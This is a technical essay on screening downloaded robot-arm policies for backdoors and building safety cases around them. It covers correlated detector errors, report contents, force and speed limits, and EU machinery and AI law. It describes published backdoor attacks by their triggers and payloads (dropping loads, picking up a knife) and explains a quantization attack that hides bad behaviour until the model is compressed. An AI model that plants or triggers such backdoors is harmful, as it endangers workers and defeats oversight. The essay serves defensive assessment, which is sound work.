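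### When two screens miss the same backdoors

A second screen could lower the estimate further. Suppose it also has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two screens' errors were unrelated, a backdoored policy would have a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of passing both, and two clean results would lower the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22,500.

But suppose both screens search the camera image for a patch, and the 20% of backdoors they miss are the ones with trigger words or starting poses. Every backdoor that gets past one screen then gets past the other too. If m is the miss rate of each screen and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

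m² + ρm(1 − m)

The next table shows what this does to the estimate, assuming that false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

| Correlation between the screens' errors | Backdoored policies that pass both | Probability after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 in 22,500 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 1 in 6,200 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 in 4,700 |

Two screens can tend to miss the same backdoors even when their methods have nothing in common, because some backdoors are hard for both to detect. Suppose each screen misses 5% of the easier half of backdoors and 35% of the harder half, or 20% overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both screens miss 0.25% of the easier backdoors and 12.25% of the harder ones. That averages 6.25% of all backdoors, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all backdoors.

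The relationship between two screens' misses can also work in the buyer's favour. If one screen catches every image trigger and misses 40% of trigger words, and the other does the reverse, each misses 20% of an even mixture, but together they miss none. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) similarly concluded that the value of combining methods for finding software bugs depends on how good each method is and on how their results depend on each other. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found that running several diverse versions of a program side by side clearly helps, but that it is hard to work out how much the diversity has helped in a particular system.

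TrojAI's detectors tended to agree. Reese and colleagues report that in the first nine rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the test set. These correlations don't directly measure how often detectors miss the same backdoored models. Two perfect detectors would agree completely without missing anything, and many of the entries were successive versions from the same team. To find out how much a second screen adds, a tester needs to count the backdoored models that both screens missed.

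Reese and colleagues warn that combining highly correlated detectors can amplify their errors. In one image-classification round, a combination of 12 detectors had a cross-entropy of 0.27 on the test set but 0.72 on the held-back set, which is slightly worse than giving every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor.

File scanners have had the same problem on a public host. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious file that had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished. The file contained ordinary malware and no real weights, but a buyer who treated each clean verdict as independent evidence would have been far too confident that it was safe.

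### What a screening report must state

Readers can't apply Bayes' rule to a report that only calls a policy "clean". A screening report should identify the exact files by hash, since a result for the original download doesn't cover the compressed version on the robot. It should also state the method, its version, and the access it needed, so that someone else can repeat the work.

The report should also state the threshold and how the screeners chose it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), for example, measures how far a model is from a pool of clean ones and picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This weights both rates equally, regardless of how rare backdoors are or how harmful a miss would be. It would select a threshold with a 95% detection rate and a 15% false-alarm rate over one with 80% and 5%,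 although a flag at the first threshold would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 0.6%. The screeners should also fix the threshold before they look at the suspect policy.

Fu and colleagues set a good example for reporting rates. They froze their thresholds, named the attacks, and gave Wilson intervals, which show how far chance could have moved a rate. For a rate p measured on n items, the 95% interval is

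[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Their error rates are per rollout, however, while the calculation for a downloaded policy requires rates per policy. At TMT's false-alarm rate of 0.57% per rollout, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent clean rollouts would be 99.7%.

The manufacturer could measure rates per policy by planting backdoors in its own copies. Suppose it fine-tunes 60 copies with known backdoors, 20 of each type, and 40 without. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for retraining, making and screening all 100 would cost about $12,000. The report might then look like this, with invented results:

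| Entry | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Files | Compressed policy on the robot, with the SHA-256 hash of every file |
| Method | In-house simulator tests, version 1.2: a mark at 256 image positions, 1,000 added objects, 32,000 single tokens added to the instruction |
| Access needed | The policy's files, a simulator of the packing bench and about 47 GPU-hours per policy |
| Threshold, fixed in advance | Marks and objects: the robot fails three rollouts and three repeats. Tokens: the gripper opens while carrying a box, in three different images |
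| Detection rate, image marks | 19 of 20 (95%; interval 76–99%) |
| Detection rate, objects | 12 of 20 (60%; interval 39–78%) |
| Detection rate, trigger words | 8 of 20 (40%; interval 22–61%) |
| False-alarm rate, all tests together | 2 of 40 (5%; interval 1–17%) |
| Result | No flag |
| Not examined | Starting poses, joint readings, longer phrases, combined triggers, objects missing from the simulator, slow drift, payloads that often fail to appear |

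The 5% may not be a real false-alarm rate, because the 40 copies without a planted backdoor were made from the suspect download and would probably share any backdoor in it.

A clean result would lower a 1 in 1,000 probability of an object-triggered backdoor to about 1 in 2,400 at the measured rates, or to about 1 in 1,360 at the least favourable ends of both intervals. The manufacturer should not change its estimate for a backdoor triggered by the starting pose.

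## Where do these checks fit in a robot's safety assessment?

A screening report helps a firm estimate how likely its policy is to carry a backdoor. A safety assessment has to establish how likely people are to get hurt, and how badly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps that a machine's manufacturer must take:

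1. Define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

In the last step, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains. For a packing arm that could crush a hand against the bench, this might mean choosing a less powerful arm with rounded edges, then adding a function that stops it on contact, and finally training the workers.

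Backdoor screening does none of these things, because an arm can crush a hand just as hard after its policy passes. The results are evidence for the third step, where they may lower the estimated probability that the policy will command a dangerous movement.

### Failures that somebody has planned

Safety engineers often estimate probability from how often parts fail. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine safety controls, grades a safety function by its expected rate of dangerous failures per hour. At performance level d, which is common for robots, the rate is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per hour. A safety function that operates 2,000 hours a year therefore has at most about a 0.2% chance of a dangerous failure in that year. Engineers can lower the chance further by duplicating a part, since two relays rarely wear out at the same time.

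This reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor. The attacker can trigger it when a worker's hand is under the gripper. Comparing the outputs of two computers running the same policy would catch a faulty memory chip but not the backdoor, because the same trigger would make both send the command to open the gripper.

Assessments also account for honest mistakes. The Machinery Regulation defines foreseeable misuse as use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as reaching past the arm to free a stuck box. Sabotage by a training contractor isn't that kind of behaviour, so an assessor who works only from a list of likely mistakes will probably leave it out.

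Security engineers rate threats by the attacker instead. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control system security define four security levels, ranging from level 1 for casual or accidental violations to level 4 for attackers with sophisticated means, large resources and specialist skills. An assessor can similarly ask who could plant a backdoor in a policy, who could show the arm the trigger, and what the worst movement is that the arm could then make. For a deliberate attack, it is safest to assume that the trigger will appear at the worst moment.

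### A safety case for the packing arm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer's top claim might be that its robot arm will not injure anyone while packing boxes at a particular bench. No evidence can prove that claim, so in practice it means that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Two branches of argument support the claim. Branch A is that the policy is unlikely to carry a backdoor, and branch B is that the arm won't injure anyone even if the policy does carry one.

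| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The files are the ones the publisher released | Hashes, and a signature if there is one | The publisher's own files contain the backdoor |
| A2. No code in the files changes the arm's movements | Code review and conversion to safetensors | The backdoor is in the weights |
| A3. Screening found no backdoor of the types tested | The screening report | The trigger is of another type, or the screen missed it |
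| A4. Nobody added a backdoor during fine-tuning or compression | Reviewed recordings, hashes and scripts | A bad recording that the reviewer missed |
| B1. The arm stays within safe limits of speed, force and space | Measurements on the real arm | The firm set the limits for contact with a hand, and the arm hits a head |
| B2. The gripper can't drop a load where it could hurt someone | Tests of a release interlock | The interlock takes its information from the policy |
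| B3. Nothing within the arm's reach can cut, burn or poison | Inspections of the bench | Somebody leaves a knife there |
| B4. Neither the policy nor its computer can change these protections | A review of connections and passwords, and attempts to change the settings | One person can change both the policy and the safety settings |

A1 and A4 establish what happened to the files. Only A3 addresses a backdoor that was already in the download, and it is the weakest claim because a clean result may lower the estimated risk only modestly.

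Branch A is even weaker for a firm with many robots. Suppose the estimated probability of a backdoor is 1 in 4,700 and the firm runs the same policy on 1,000 arms. Either all the arms have the backdoor or none do, so they share one risk rather than carrying 1,000 separate ones. If they do have it, an attacker who can put the trigger in front of many arms, for instance by printing it on a common type of box, could activate the backdoor in all of them on the same day.

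Branch B can do more because its evidence doesn't depend on finding the trigger, such as the mug or word an attacker chose. The tester can disconnect the policy and send the arm the worst commands the policy could produce, such as full speed towards a force gauge or an open gripper at the top of a lift. OpenVLA's output is seven numbers with fixed ranges, so a tester can cover the extremes of each in an afternoon. Testing long sequences of commands takes more work.

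The branches also need to be independent. A dishonest technician who recalibrates the arm could set the State Backdoor's starting pose, and if they also had the password for the safety settings, they could defeat both branches. The manufacturer can make this harder by giving the two jobs to different people and having a third person check the safety settings after each service.

### Limits that the policy can't change

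On a typical arm built for work near people, the computer running the policy sends target positions to the robot's controller, which drives the motors. A separate safety controller reads the joint sensors and calculates the arm's position and speed. If either exceeds its limit, the safety controller triggers a protective stop, whatever the policy has commanded.

ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), has clauses on speed monitoring, protective stops and software limits on the arm's motion. For robots that share a space with people, it also has clauses on speed and separation monitoring and on power and force limiting. According to The Robot Report, the requirements for these collaborative applications come from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066.

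Separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it. In a simplified form, the distance it needs is

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + c

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the arm's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the arm takes to stop, d_s the distance it covers while stopping, and c an allowance for measurement errors and for reaching with a hand. With v_h = 1.6 m/s, v_r = 1 m/s, t_r = 0.1 s, t_s = 0.3 s, d_s = 0.15 m and c = 0.2 m, the distance is about 1.1 metres. The manufacturer's workers stand closer than that, so the arm would be stopped for much of the day. A common compromise is for the arm to move quickly when nobody is near and switch to slow, force-limited movement when somebody approaches.

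Force limiting allows contact but keeps it below a level that would injure someone. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is its effective mass, and m_R is the effective mass of the arm, which is the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg box, the document's values for a brief impact give a speed limit of about 1.35 m/s for a hand and 0.58 m/s for a chest.

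The difference matters because an assessor normally decides which body parts the arm could hit from the movements the task requires. If the arm only works just above the bench, the assessor may reasonably consider only hands and forearms. But a backdoored policy can raise the arm to the height of a person's chest or face. The manufacturer should therefore either set a speed that is safe for every body part the arm could reach or have the safety controller keep the arm below a certain height.

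The policy can still affect the safety function through some settings. Many arms estimate contact force by comparing the motors' expected and actual effort, and the expected effort depends on the load's mass. If the policy's software sends the controller that mass, a wrong value could make the force limit less accurate. ISO lists payload setting as a separate clause, and the manufacturer should check who or what can change that setting on its arm.

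The sensor that detects people must also be separate from the policy. A safety-rated laser scanner meets that condition. If the manufacturer instead uses a downloaded neural network to detect people, branch B depends on another model that could carry a backdoor, which might make it fail to detect anyone wearing a certain badge.

### Payloads that the limits stop, and those they don't

The table applies these protections to the published attacks. Its entries are reasoned judgments, because none of the attack papers tested its backdoor against a full set of industrial safety functions.

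| Payload | What independent limits do | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails (BadVLA) | Limit the speed and force of any contact | Stopped production, damaged goods |
| The arm moves the wrong way (State Backdoor) | Limit speed and force, and stop the arm at the edge of its permitted space | A light knock, or a hand trapped at low force |
| The arm picks up the wrong object (GoBA) | Limit how fast it moves the object | A cut from a sharp object, a spill, a wrong order |
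| The gripper opens (DropVLA) | Nothing, unless there is a release interlock | A falling box |
| The arm drifts off course (SilentDrift) | Stop it at the edge of its permitted space | Misplaced or crushed goods inside that space |

The force limits assume that the arm and its load are blunt. In *TMT*'s test on a real arm, the backdoored policy picked up a knife, which can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. A safety controller that reads only joint positions can't distinguish a knife from a carrot. The simplest and best protection is to keep sharp tools and dangerous substances out of the arm's reach.

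Dropped loads need a separate safeguard. The Machinery Regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected, and DropVLA's backdoor makes the robot drop what it is holding. Grippers that stay closed when the power fails don't prevent this, because the policy commands the gripper to open. The manufacturer could add an interlock that allows opening only when the joint sensors show the gripper low over the packing area. The arm then couldn't release a badly gripped box anywhere else, and the firm would need a manual release in case the gripper closed on somebody's fingers.

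The lift height also matters. A 5 kg box lands with about 44 joules of energy after falling 90 centimetres, but about 5 joules after falling 10 centimetres. Safety shoes with standard toecaps withstand 200 joules, but they don't protect a hand on the bench. Keeping lifts low is better than relying on shoes, and the regulation also gives it higher priority.

A protective stop can also create a hazard. If the arm stops while pressing someone's hand against the bench, it may hold the hand there. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving the arm without drive power, and the manufacturer should practise freeing a trapped hand.

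No safety function protects the product. An arm that puts the wrong medicine in a box still moves at a safe speed, and the injury may happen weeks later in somebody's home. To avoid relying on branch A alone for payloads like this, the firm needs a separate check that doesn't use the policy's cameras or software, such as weighing each box or scanning its contents.

### Published methods and safety cases

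AMLAS is the best-known method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the safety case that uses that evidence.

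AMLAS mainly suits a developer who controls the training data. It requires the developer to show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set of 300 demonstrations with one malicious recording could easily pass the checks for relevance, completeness and balance. An accuracy check might catch the recording, but only if someone compared what the arm did with the instruction. A firm that downloads a policy can't run these checks on the pretraining data, so it would have to mark that part of the argument as unsupported.

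*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete example of a safety case built with AMLAS, for a network that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking in a simulated car. A second network rejects camera images that look unlike the training data. This resembles the monitors for robot policies, but it protects against unfamiliar images, not against a trigger that someone has trained the main network to respond to.

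The closest match to branch B comes from work on language models. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak data. A red team builds a version of the agent that tries as hard as it can to get past the company's protections, and the safety case depends on how well those protections hold rather than on the agent being trustworthy. Sending a robot arm the worst possible commands applies the same idea.

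None of these works appears to use backdoor screening results as evidence for a safety claim, and there seems to be no public safety case for an arm run by a VLA. This is unsurprising because nobody has independently measured how well screening works on VLAs. AMLAS could include a screening result under verification if the safety requirements name the trigger types and the firm reports what it didn't test.

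### What standards and laws require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a firm that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer, even if it never sells a robot. ISO treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 of the standard covers the finished application. A manufacturer that combines an arm, a gripper and a downloaded policy into a packing cell therefore probably has to assess the whole cell itself.

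Two of the regulation's requirements are relevant to backdoors. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on protection against corruption, requires the manufacturer to identify software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

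Hashes, access controls and logs would do much to meet the first requirement. It is less clear whether that requirement covers a backdoor that was already in the policy when the firm downloaded it, because in that case nobody corrupted anything on the machine. The second requirement fits better, because showing the arm a trigger is a malicious attempt to create a hazard. A firm might argue that the attack isn't reasonably foreseeable because nobody has found a backdoored robot policy in use, but each published attack weakens that argument. Neither section mentions screening.

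The design of the safety case may affect how much of this applies to the policy. If the safety controller alone keeps people safe, the manufacturer can argue that the policy isn't critical for compliance. But if the manufacturer relies on the policy not to drop boxes on people, the policy is critical, and the manufacturer has to protect it accordingly.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of pretrained components used in training, but it doesn't specify how to detect either kind of poisoning.

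The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the duties for high-risk AI systems apply and postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026. Systems in listed areas of use, such as biometric identification, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

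It also removed machinery from the list of products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Article 15 will therefore not apply directly to a packing robot, although older guidance may suggest that it will.

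Even the new requirements may not cover the manufacturer's policy. They will apply to AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For products, this normally means AI that is a safety component or the product itself, where an independent conformity assessment is required. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation doesn't perform a safety function, but the definition of a safety component also includes any part whose failure endangers people. A policy that can drop a heavy box on someone might meet that definition, but the machine would also have to require an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, which probably excludes a fixed packing policy with a separate safety controller.

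The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that a company places on the EU market. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. It requires manufacturers to take due care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, don't compromise a product's security. This requirement probably covers a downloaded policy in a robot that a company sells. The act doesn't appear to cover a packing cell that a firm builds only for itself, though it would cover the arm and controller the firm buys.

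| Text | What it requires that bears on backdoors | Applies from | Names a screening method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Protection against corruption; control systems that withstand foreseeable attacks | 20 January 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against data and model poisoning in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; not directly for machinery | No |
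| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Protection consistent with the AI Act's | By 2 August 2028 | The Omnibus sets none |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Due care with third-party components; protection of software and data; a bill of materials | 11 December 2027 | No |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Cybersecurity as far as it affects robot safety | Published February 2025; voluntary | No heading for one |
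| IEC 62443 | Secure development, control of outside components, integrity checks on software | Voluntary | None for neural-network weights |

The cybersecurity clause in ISO 10218-1 shares a single page with two other clauses, so it can't contain much detail. The Robot Report says the new requirements cover cybersecurity only as far as it applies to industrial robot safety. IEC 62443 is more thorough. Its part on product development requires developers to manage the security risks of components from outside suppliers, and its part on components requires software integrity checks. A firm could meet both requirements with a signed policy that contains a backdoor.

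Manufacturers' associations have tried to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear and that the relevant standards won't arrive until late 2026. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million for each platform design, and the European Trade Union Confederation's opposition to a delay. The unions point out that hazards from remote access to machines are not new. The Omnibus amended other parts of the Machinery Regulation in July but kept the application date of 20 January 2027.

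A firm that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the planned European standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, was still a draft in March 2026, according to IBF Solutions. Until such standards exist, a firm has to justify its own choice of checks, and an inspector has no agreed level of backdoor screening to compare those checks with.

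### Which checks to repeat after a change

A safety case applies to one set of files on one machine. The table lists the minimum checks that the manufacturer should repeat when something changes.

| Change | Files and provenance | Screening and test runs | Safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Review the new demonstrations; record new hashes | Compare weights before and after; repeat trigger tests; retrain the monitor | Only if speeds, loads or layout change |
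| Compression (quantisation) | Record the script and the hashes of its input and output | Repeat trigger tests on the compressed policy; retrain the monitor | Confirm that the slower or faster policy doesn't affect them |
| New adapter | Treat it as a download from a new supplier | Screen the adapter and the combined policy; repeat trigger tests; retrain the monitor | Only if speeds, loads or layout change |
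| Remote update | Check the signature and every file before installation | Repeat everything that applies to a new policy | Check that the update left their settings alone |
| New gripper, box or bench layout | Update the record of the installation | Repeat tests that depend on the objects and camera view | Repeat the measurements |

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows that compressing a language model can bring back hidden bad behaviour, even though compression isn't meant to teach the model anything. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each full-precision weight can move and still round to the same compressed value. The attacker then trains the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range, so the published model behaves well until a user compresses it. Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot policy,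 but many users compress OpenVLA, so the manufacturer should run its behavioural tests on the compressed file.

An adapter can change any movement the policy makes, even though it is small enough to seem like a minor setting. Its file contains only the change to the weights, so the firm can screen that change without first subtracting a base model.

Remote updates are the hardest to manage because they can arrive when nobody is ready to test them. The manufacturer should turn off automatic installation, test the new policy on a separate arm, and keep the old version so it can switch back quickly. It can install an urgent security fix for the surrounding software without accepting new weights if the supplier ships the two separately.

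Changing a robot's policy can also have legal consequences. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A digital change can count as one, but only if the original manufacturer hadn't planned for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures. A policy that stays within the existing speed, force and space limits probably won't count. The firm still needs to repeat the tests, because even a change that isn't a substantial modification can introduce a backdoor.

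### Who should hold the evidence

No single company can supply all the evidence in the safety case. Only the publisher can list the training data and sign the original files. A fine-tuning contractor should hand over its script, its recordings and the hashes of the files it received and returned. The arm's maker can show how reliable the speed limits and protective stops are, but it doesn't know what the gripper will carry or who will stand beside it. The firm that assembles the packing cell, or the integrator it hires, has to measure contact forces, screen the final policy and put the safety argument together.

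Only the people who run the cell can collect evidence of its alarms, dropped boxes and the times when someone restarts the arm without looking at the bench. Their log should record the policy's hash with each incident, so that an investigator can tell whether the problem began with a particular version.

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years, and a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Companies in the supply chain must be able to name their suppliers for 10 years. The regulation doesn't specifically require anyone to keep old policy weights, but the manufacturer should keep them with the documentation. A 15-gigabyte file costs little to store, and without it nobody could test the old policy for a trigger discovered later.
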